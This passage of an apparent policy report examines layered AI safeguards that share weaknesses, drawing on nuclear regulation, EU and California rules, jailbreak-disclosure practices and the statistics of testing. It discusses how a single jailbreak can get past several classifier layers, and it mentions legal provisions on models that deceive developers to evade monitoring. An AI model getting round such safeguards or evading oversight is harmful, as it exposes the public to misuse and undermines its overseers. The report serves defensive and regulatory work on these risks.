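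Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the parts are independent, and Barrett and colleagues point out that they may not be. The same budget, people and research could support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. Here, the dependence would probably make the calculation too pessimistic, because every part must succeed. Two claims that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true if they are independent, and a 90% chance if they are always true or false together. With layered safety measures, only one has to work, so multiplying their failure rates makes the system look safer than it is if the layers tend to fail together.

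Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about all the parts and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues say this also assumes independence, but it gives a valid lower limit whether or not the parts are independent, since the probability that at least one part fails can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. The limit is often too low to be useful, and in their example it is zero.

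In a safety case, it would be safer for a developer to use the measured joint failure rate of the complete system than to give each layer's failure rate and claim that the failures are independent. Independence would be very hard to defend, given that Yang could not establish it even for written rules and a language-model judge. To use the joint rate, the developer would need to support claims that the test requests resemble likely misuse, that the grader is reliable, and that the design review left no serious shared cause untested. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that two sources of evidence can justify more confidence together if they rely on "sufficiently different underlying mechanisms". The dependency table could help show whether they do.

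Reviewers of the case would then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of defeaters for arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Layers matter less in those arguments, and none of the checklist's questions is directly about shared causes of failure, but several can be adapted to layers.

| Defeater in the checklist | Example for a claim that layers fail independently |
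|---|---|
| Circularity | The developer used one of the classifiers under test to select the test requests |
| Equivocation | "Independent" means separately built in one claim and separately failing in another |
| Interdependencies with other systems | Both classifiers need the same software service |
| Interaction between safety cases | One case relies on account monitoring that another assumes is off for some customers |
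| Overconfidence | Nobody has compared the joint failure rate with an outside test |
| Groupthink | The team has no member whose job is to look for shared causes |

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim challenged by a defeater (a specific doubt about the claim) counts as unsupported until someone shows the defeater to be wrong or the developer formally accepts a small remaining doubt. Every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported. If the argument for release depends on two layers being independent, an unanswered question about their training data leaves the whole case incomplete.

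Developers may not look very hard for such questions, since they usually want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of challenge, first by the team, then by colleagues who did not write the case, and finally by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

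A review can easily have a shared cause of failure itself, as another proposal by Barrett and colleagues shows. To estimate how likely each defeater was to be confirmed, they set up a panel of 50 simulated experts, such as economists and policy analysts, all of them copies of GPT-4o mini with different instructions. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. When the researchers repeated the estimates for the defeaters ten times, the results usually varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which they saw as a sign of consistency. But one model answering in several roles can repeat the same mistake in all of them. A panel of different models, or the mix of models and people that they suggest for future work, would be a better check.

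Safety engineers have also criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many of the proposed cases rely mainly on tests of the finished model to justify its release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

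This criticism applies especially to shared causes, because a developer chooses base models, training data and policies long before release, and replacing them later is expensive. If it begins the safety case during development, it can ask for a second data source while that is still a small change. Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, which records each hazard and who is responsible for reducing it. A shared cause could have its own entry, so that someone rechecks it whenever a new model or classifier uses the same component.

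Their example of reducing risk would benefit from such a check. They suggest that a developer first use human feedback to discourage help with weapons, then reduce the remaining risk with deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules. Both methods train the same model, so the developer should find out whether deliberative alignment works on the requests the model still helps with after training on human feedback. The check would fit into their framework, which requires the developer to document the remaining risk after each step and decide whether to accept it.

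A safety case is less useful if nobody in the company understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that AI systems can now produce coherent-looking documents whose reasoning no person has followed. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict how the system would behave and identify what they don't understand. For a system with layered safeguards, the approver might have to predict which layers would still work if a particular base model turned out to be defective.

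They also consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use a general-purpose AI model to write its code. Such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, which they could build into their own, but developers don't currently provide one. If the company added a monitor from another supplier, it would have little way to find out whether the monitor and the coding model had been trained on the same data.

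## How mandatory self-assessment and reporting might work

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer's safety layers share a weakness unless the developer looks for one and reports what it finds. AI developers mostly decide whether to do either. Nuclear regulation is a useful precedent because a company that wants to install a digital safety system in an American nuclear plant has to do both.

### The nuclear regulator's assessment

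In 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could disable several protections at once. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now requires anyone who applies to use a digital control system to assess the plant's "defense in depth and diversity". NRC staff review the assessment using its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). Specialists in control systems, reactors and human factors take part because the review covers how the whole plant would respond to a failure.

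The applicant first assumes that a hidden design defect disables every copy of the system at once. Engineers can fully test only relatively simple digital systems, and traditional design analysis can't predict how often such failures happen. The applicant therefore combines the assumed failure with each event in the plant's accident analysis. For example, it might work out what would happen if a coolant pipe broke and every channel of the digital shutdown system failed to respond.

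The applicant also considers what happens if the system acts when it shouldn't. If the emergency cooling starts only partially but a false signal shows that it has fully started, operators can take longer to sort out the problem than if the cooling had failed completely.

For each assumed failure, the applicant must show that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure is not a significant risk. A marked-up copy of the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows that this "must" was "may" in an earlier draft.

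An applicant can rule out a shared failure by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs, or by building the system from parts that work differently. These parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could stop the system from doing its job. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them.

Alternatively, the applicant can rely on a separate backup if it documents why the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup is required if the shared failure is a significant risk and the applicant can't show that its other protections are adequate.

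A human operator can serve as the backup, but the operator's controls should connect to the plant downstream of the equipment that might fail. By the same reasoning, human reviewers at an AI company don't back up a classifier if they see only the conversations it flags.

The required rigor of the assessment depends on how important the system is. The reactor's shutdown system needs a more rigorous assessment than the chiller that cools the control room, because staff could deal with a failed chiller in other ways. If a minor system is connected to a more important one, the applicant must assess it by the stricter standard. The NRC has published a method for measuring a system's diversity, but its staff do not accept a score as the only justification for a design, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

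### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear regulators set clear limits on how much radiation a plant may release after a shared digital failure. If the failure coincides with a disturbance that engineers expect during the plant's life, the release must not exceed 10% of the dose guideline. For rarer and more serious accidents, the limit is the full guideline. AI developers have no agreed list of misuses to analyse and no agreed limit on how many harmful answers may get through. A regulator could require them to measure joint failure, but would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

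The nuclear assessment is also about defects that unusual conditions trigger by accident. When an application describes cybersecurity features, NRC staff check only that those features don't interfere with the safety functions. An assessor of AI safeguards, however, has to assume someone is searching for an input that defeats them all.

Backups are easier to separate in a power plant than in an AI system, because an operator's switch can bypass the plant's computer, while many AI safeguards depend on the main model. Plant operators also need approval before they make a major change to a safety system, but AI developers may have to update a classifier within days of learning about a new jailbreak.

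The nuclear rules may change, because a presidential order signed in May 2025 requires the NRC to review its regulations and revise them wholesale (NRC, 2026).

Assuming a failure is the part of the nuclear approach that transfers best to AI. A developer could assume that a defect in one dataset defeats every layer trained on it, then identify which layers would remain. The developer wouldn't need an estimate of how likely the defect is, which it seldom has.

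### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission says these duties affect only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, obtaining access to a model or having it recalled, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

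Companies that sign the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life, to keep checking whether their protections work, and to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they proceed. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that companies must send the EU's AI Office a report on risks and protections before they put a model on the market. They have two days to report an incident in which the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

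None of these provisions specifically requires a company to check whether its protections share a weakness. But a company can't assess how well its protections work together by testing each one alone, so a regulator could reasonably ask for results from testing them together. The code also often calls for companies to use at least the state of the art. If joint testing becomes normal among leading developers, that standard could come to include it.

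The code also requires independent outside evaluations, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip them if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark results. The second exemption saves effort, but if the evaluators missed a weakness in the first model, a similar model might have the same weakness and never receive an outside evaluation.

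### What American laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

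A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses these risks, applies protections, and reviews before a release whether those protections are adequate. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

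SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, and none of its duties specifically concerns shared weaknesses. A developer could comply by publishing a separate failure rate for each layer, even if the same requests defeated every layer. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that called its layers independent when its own tests showed otherwise might break the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

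Under SB 53, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered a jailbreak that defeated every layer of safeguards, but had no evidence that anyone had used it, generally wouldn't have to file an incident report.

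The European and Californian requirements overlap enough that METR (2025) has published a template for a single safety framework based on both. A shared template could make it easier to add questions about dependence between safety layers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that developers must register with the state from November 2026. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable, the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported.

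### A possible duty to report shared weaknesses

A legislature could build a more specific duty from parts of these rules. The hypothetical design below combines the NRC's assessment and SB 53 with two proposals by researchers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what developers could report and to whom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could check developers' claims.

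The duty could apply to the large developers that SB 53 already covers, and only to dangers they rely on safeguards to prevent. If a developer can show that its model cannot meaningfully help with biological weapons, it has less reason to document the layers that would block such help. Once the model might be able to help, the developer would have to report on those layers. It would assess each danger separately, because the layers that block biological misuse may differ from those that stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions.

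Developers would have to submit the first report before release. They would conduct a new review after any change that might make the layers more alike, such as building a classifier on the same base model as another layer, or after someone discovers a new jailbreak that defeats several layers. Routine adjustments to a classifier's blocking threshold would not require a new review. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that an audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that those conclusions lapse when the conditions change.

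In the earlier hypothetical, the developer's four layers had all learned from examples written by its main model. The developer's report on biological misuse might contain the following.

| Part of the report | What the developer would enter | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Refusals, two classifiers and an activation probe | The public |
| Dependency table | All four layers learned from the same synthetic examples | The regulator and auditor |
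| Assumed failure | A gap in those examples defeats all four, leaving only account monitoring | The regulator and auditor |
| Joint test | 20 of 500 requests written by specialists got past all four layers | The public would see the overall result after a repair |
| Known shared cause | The examples rarely cover diseases of crops and livestock | The regulator and auditor, and other developers in general terms |
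| Remedy | Retrain the output classifier on separate data, then test again | The public would see the deadline and whether the developer met it |

If a developer found no joint failures in a test of 50 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. After a test of 5,000, it could be only as high as about 0.06%. The developer should therefore report the number of requests, along with who wrote them, how it graded the answers and how many harmless requests the system blocked.

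As in the nuclear assessment, the developer would have to respond to each shared cause by removing it, adding a layer that doesn't depend on it, or explaining why the remaining risk is small. In the example, relying on account monitoring alone would be a weak response.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Under SB 53, a developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit a report on shared weaknesses. The public could learn that a weakness existed and whether the developer had repaired it, without learning which requests exploited it.

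Kolt and colleagues would share confidential information with three groups. Government agencies would receive everything, including commercially sensitive details of how developers build and use their models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and protections. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. Information about a shared dataset, for example, concerns both how a model is developed and how its safeguards are weak.

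Their proposal also covers near misses, in which harm could have happened but didn't. These include joint failures that a developer finds in a test, so the proposal would fill a gap in SB 53.

Reports from several companies would let a regulator find shared causes that no single company could see. If the four developers affected by the Irregular incidents had each named the supplier of their test environments in a confidential report, a regulator could have noticed beforehand how many of them depended on Irregular. The reports wouldn't have revealed the open internet connection, but they would have given the regulator a good reason to inspect Irregular's systems first.

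Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive it, which would encourage companies to take part. This makes sense for a voluntary system but is less suitable for urgent warnings, because people could be harmed if a developer that hadn't contributed never heard about a serious jailbreak. A mandatory system would need less of this encouragement, so the regulator could warn every affected developer.

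### Who would check the reports

NRC staff review nuclear assessments themselves, but few governments have enough AI specialists to do the same for every major release. Kolt and colleagues expect that building this capacity will take governments significant time and talent. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

Private auditors could do much of the checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine one system over a limited period and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading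 developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

An audit of shared weaknesses would need the second level, because the causes are often spread across a company. One team may choose the base model while another buys the training data and a third runs the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole system. An auditor would make this error by testing each classifier separately and then declaring the layered system safe.

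The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment describes a related practice, the holistic review, in which outside experts examine the developer's reasoning, including whether its safety layers prevent single points of failure. The Forum notes that such reviews rely on documents, which describe the system the developer intended and may not match the one it runs. Assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods would partly close this gap. For a report on shared weaknesses, the auditor could write some of the test requests and run them through the complete system.

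Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and they want standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. None of these measures would prevent auditors from all making the same mistake. The Forum also notes that few organisations can currently do this work.

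Employees could provide another check. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A staff member who knew that two supposedly separate classifiers were trained on the same data could correct a report that an auditor had accepted.

### Penalties and the fear of liability

The regulator should treat a developer that honestly reports a weakness differently from one that hides it. Penalising every shared weakness would give developers a reason not to look for them. SB 53's rule on false statements is a better model because it penalises developers for misrepresenting a risk, not for finding one. Under the hypothetical duty, a developer could face a penalty for leaving a known shared dataset out of its report, but not if it reported the dataset and proposed a credible repair.

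A developer might still worry that its report could help someone sue it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warned that fear of creating evidence of negligence can discourage developers from documenting risks. A mandatory test would weaken the incentive to avoid keeping a record, since a developer that did so would break the law.

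Legislators could go further and prevent courts from using the reports as evidence. This would encourage companies to report frankly, but it could also make it harder for victims to show that a company had known about a danger and done nothing. A narrower protection could cover only weaknesses that the company repaired by the agreed deadline.

### Reports from outside researchers

A company's own review will miss weaknesses that nobody at the company has thought of. Outside researchers find some of them, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no good way to report what they find. Both have direct experience of the problem, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. However, FAR.AI could also benefit if companies commissioned more outside testing.

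According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay selected researchers who find jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These researchers must agree to keep their findings secret, and Anthropic's rule covers even weaknesses it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many requests, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

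These secrecy agreements are a particular problem when several companies share a weakness. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak defeats models from three developers may report it to the first and then be unsure whether the agreement allows them to warn the other two. Without a warning, those two would remain exposed to an attack that the first company already knows about.

Anthropic set up a more open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Anyone can report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this channel differs from the company's biological one more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

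One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round, grade their severity and warn every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Researchers could publish their work after an embargo long enough for the companies to fix the problem. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. A tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems into that process, although it depends on developers choosing to respond.

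A clearinghouse would also support a duty to report shared weaknesses. If one jailbreak defeated several companies' safeguards, the clearinghouse could notify the regulator, which could then ask each company to review what those safeguards had in common. For this to work, the clearinghouse would have to record which layers of each company's safeguards the jailbreak got past. A researcher usually sees only the model's final answer, so the companies would have to supply that information.

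### Objections to a reporting duty

A report on shared weaknesses could help attackers by showing them where one method defeats every layer. The danger depends partly on how well the company protects its model. FAR.AI's tests suggest that if a confidential report on Grok 4.5 leaked, attackers would learn little that they couldn't discover with little effort. A leaked report on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the same attacks, could save them much more work.

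Keeping the details from the public wouldn't fully solve this problem, because if one agency held every company's list of unrepaired weaknesses, a single break-in could expose them all. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities an agency would need. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could inspect the most sensitive material at the company under a strict secrecy agreement. The regulator might then hold only a general description of each weakness and a repair date. This would reduce the danger from a leak, but the regulator would be less able to check the auditors' work.

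The report could also become a formality. A company chooses how to describe its own layers, and it could list two base models as different even though they were trained on nearly the same text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a similar problem with jailbreaks, because developers grade the severity themselves, often by unpublished standards. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise.

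The report would be harder to fake if the developer had to predict the result of an outside test. Before the auditor ran new requests, the developer would record what share it expected to get past every layer. The hypothetical developer might have predicted 0.2%, the rate on its standard test, and the auditor would have found 4%. Such a large difference would show that the review had missed something, even if the paperwork looked complete. The auditor would have to write new requests each time, because developers could otherwise train their safeguards to pass the test.

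These requirements would cost small companies the most relative to their size, because specialists charge about the same to write 500 requests for a small developer as for a large one. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 would exempt many small developers, and a regulator could require less of those just above it, following the NRC's practice of matching the work to the importance of the system. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded company with few customers could train a model as capable as a market leader's. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future. A regulator could require such companies to complete at least the dependency table, which mostly uses records they already have.

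Developers might also avoid improving their safeguards if every change required a new review. That would be dangerous when a quick repair could stop a spreading jailbreak, so the rules could let developers deploy urgent repairs at once and review them afterwards. The regulator would need to avoid prescribing particular designs.

The NRC's experience suggests that a regulator can keep a basic requirement while changing the acceptable ways to meet it. The NRC's 1993 policy already required applicants to assess their defences against common-mode failures, according to the agency's slides. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), NRC staff asked the Commission to allow risk-based arguments, even for a plant with no separate automatic backup. The Commission approved the change in 2023, with edits. An applicant can also depart from the staff's review guidance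 if it explains how its alternative meets the regulations.

A reporting system could create new shared weaknesses if it made companies' safeguards more alike. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share data on jailbreaks so they can all train better classifiers. This would probably stop many known attacks, and weaker developers would gain the most. But if every company trained its classifiers mainly on the shared data, an attack missing from it might get past all of them. Companies could reduce this risk by using the shared data for some layers and a separate source for at least one other. The regulator could check this in the dependency tables.

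## What a review cannot verify

Even if a developer tests its layers together and reports honestly on what they share, some questions will still be open. Some of the limits are practical and would shrink with more time, money or access, but others are limits in principle and would remain however much the developer spent.

### Joint failures too rare to observe

Suppose a developer sends n harmful requests through all its layers and none gets past them. If each request has the same probability p of getting through, independently of the others, this result has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

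(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim that fewer than one harmful request in 10,000 gets through, the developer needs to test about 30,000 requests with no joint failure, or about 47,000 with one. A system with a true rate of one in 20,000 would meet that standard, but a test of 30,000 requests would still produce at least one joint failure 78% of the time.

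Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. They concluded that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again, if the observer knows nothing else about it. By this reasoning, a developer whose layers had stopped 30,000 harmful requests without a failure would have an even chance of stopping all of the next 30,000. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence. An observer who wanted to expect a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand would essentially have to believe in the million hours before testing began.

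Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure of an aircraft system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would expect to wait 114 years.

Splitting the system into layers does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote once a second, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testers can check the individual failure rates in a few million runs, but those rates don't show where in this range the system falls. In another of their examples,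 joint failures happen about a thousand times as often as independence would predict, yet 100 years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failures.

Testing time is less of an obstacle for AI safeguards. A flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, and testers can seldom run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing for the same target would take about 16 days. AI safeguards resemble this exception because a developer can run many copies of a classifier at once.

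But the developer still needs thousands of different harmful requests and a reliable way to grade the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts are now about the test equipment and how each result is judged. FAR.AI's evaluators missed about 24% of successful attacks. If a grader misses joint failures at random at that rate, the developer needs about 39,000 requests instead of 30,000. If the grader always misses one kind of harmful answer, no number of requests will reveal joint failures of that kind.

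Testing a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 for ordinary misuse is a practical problem that a large company could probably solve. Testing a claim of one in a billion would take 3 billion different harmful requests, all correctly graded, which no developer could realistically produce.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. A developer can represent ordinary users by sampling past conversations. But an attacker chooses each request after seeing how the safeguards responded to the last one, so many attack requests don't exist until the system is in use. Attackers also change their requests whenever the developer fixes a weakness.

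The developer can hire its own attackers, but their success rate only sets a lower limit on how often a determined attacker could get through. Someone else might succeed where they failed.

Reviewers can estimate an upper limit on the success rate by counting attackers instead of requests. If 20 skilled teams each spend a month attacking the system and all fail, up to about 14% of similar teams might still succeed. If the true share were 1%, there would be an 82% chance that all 20 teams failed, yet about ten of the next 1,000 such teams would succeed. The calculation also assumes that future attackers resemble the hired teams, but they may have more capable AI models or know techniques discovered after the test.

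Alotaibi and Ahmed got very different results from two types of attack. They conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the whole system, the attacker and the main model, as does how much its failures differ from those of other safeguards.

A review cannot test every possible input, because the number of possible messages to a language model is far too large. A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, Littlewood and Strigini describe proving that a system produces an output only if two modules agree. An AI developer might similarly prove that no answer reaches a user before both classifiers have scored it, so that an outage could not let answers through unchecked. The developer couldn't prove that the classifiers recognise harm, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a harmful answer. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and they apply to a description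 of the system, which may differ from the system the company runs.

### Causes that nobody has listed

A design review can cover only the shared causes of failure that the reviewers think of. Littlewood and Strigini list missing fault-tree branches and unjustified independence among the assumptions that can invalidate a reliability calculation. Engineers often derive their models from the design, so the models omit ways the real system departs from it. A reviewer relying on a document stating that Irregular's test environments had no internet access would have had no reason to add a fault-tree branch for the open connection.

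Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to include such doubts in the calculation, which is to give the assumption a probability of its own. Let A be the assumption that the list of shared causes is complete. Then

P(joint failure) ≤ P(joint failure if A is true) × P(A) + (1 − P(A))

The last term cautiously assumes that the layers will fail if the list is incomplete. Suppose the known causes give a joint failure rate of 0.1%, and the developer is 95% confident in the list. The limit is then about 5.1%, nearly all of it from doubt about the list. This is probably too pessimistic, since one missing cause would rarely affect every request. If it added joint failures on at most 2% of requests, the limit would fall to about 0.2%. But the developer would need evidence for the 2%, which is hard to get for a cause that nobody has identified.

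The 95% also needs a basis. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If the observer knows nothing else, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten complete reviews in a row would therefore give a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next is complete. Reaching 99% would take 98 complete reviews in a row. The developer would also have to know that the earlier reviews were complete, but a review with an undiscovered omission looks the same as a complete one. The new system would also have to be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

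A joint test can reveal an unlisted cause if some of the requests happen to trigger it, as the specialists' requests did in the earlier hypothetical review. More reviewers and more varied tests make such discoveries more likely, but even in principle, no review can show that its list of causes is complete.

### Changes after the review

Changing one layer can make evidence about the others out of date. If the developer replaces the main model, an activation probe will read different activations. If the developer revises the policy, some answers graded as safe in earlier tests may now count as failures. If the developer retrains a classifier on data that another layer already uses, the two may end up with the same weakness.

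A repair can also make a system less safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. The only way they see to rule out a bad repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A developer can rerun its old tests after retraining a classifier, but this only checks whether the classifier has become worse on the requests in those tests.

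Successive repairs also tend to bring smaller gains, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker could look for them.

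The requests can change even if the developer leaves the safeguards alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of 805 general instructions, but the rate was different on other collections of harmless prompts. A company that enters a new market or acquires a new kind of customer could see similar changes in how often its safeguards block harmless requests.

Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company is governed, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Between reviews, automated monitoring would check for changes in the system's behavior or settings. For example, it could record which model answered each request and so reveal substitutions like those Yang encountered.

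Keeping reviews up to date is mainly a practical problem, but it requires a lot of testing. A developer that updated a classifier every week and tested its layers on 30,000 requests each time would run about 1.6 million tests a year and need a steady supply of new requests.

### Reviewers with something in common

The developer knows its system best but has a stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues compare self-review to companies "grading their own homework", a practice with a mixed record in many industries. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, so good intentions would not fully solve the problem.

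An outside auditor has less interest in a favourable result but depends on what the company provides. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. An auditor who sees only the final scores, for instance, can't check whether the company trained the classifiers on the same data. More access would reduce this limit, but it wouldn't help an auditor who overlooked the same causes of failure as the developer's staff because both had learned to look for the same things.

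AI reviewers could read far more than people can, including every example in a large training set. But a reviewer built on the same base model as a classifier may miss what the classifier misses. The developer could test the reviewer by removing some topics from a dataset and checking whether it detects the gaps. Detecting 90% of them would show that the reviewer can find the kinds of gaps people think to create, but it might still miss most of the gaps that arise because the base model doesn't recognise a kind of harm.

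A reviewer from another company would be better, although models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Developers can therefore reduce the dependence between the reviewer and the system, but to be certain that none remains, they would need another review, and someone would have to check that reviewer's independence too.

### Caps on claimed reliability

Nuclear regulators face many of these limits too, and one of their responses is to restrict what operators may claim. Some systems use redundant or diverse parts to achieve high reliability. In its assessment principles, published in 2014 and revised in 2020, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says operators should generally not claim that common causes will disable such a system less than once in every 100,000 times it has to act. The office describes this figure as its judgement of the best that current data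 and methods could support for a simple system.

For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. In exceptional circumstances, ONR will consider a more favourable claim if the operator has strong data. An operator that needs higher reliability than common-cause failures allow should use at least two independent safety measures.

The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the reasoning behind the cap, which is that common-cause failure limits a system's overall reliability however many redundant parts it has. But the draft's principle on common-cause failure does not include a numerical limit.

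An AI regulator could refuse to accept a claimed joint failure rate below one in 1,000 for layers that might fail for the same reason. A developer with ten layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests could then claim one in 1,000 at best, instead of the one in ten billion it would get by multiplying. Measured rates might often be worse than this cap, so it would mainly restrict rates that developers calculate without testing the whole system. In Yang's study, for example, four judges and the written rules together missed two of 560 dangerous actions, or about one in 280.

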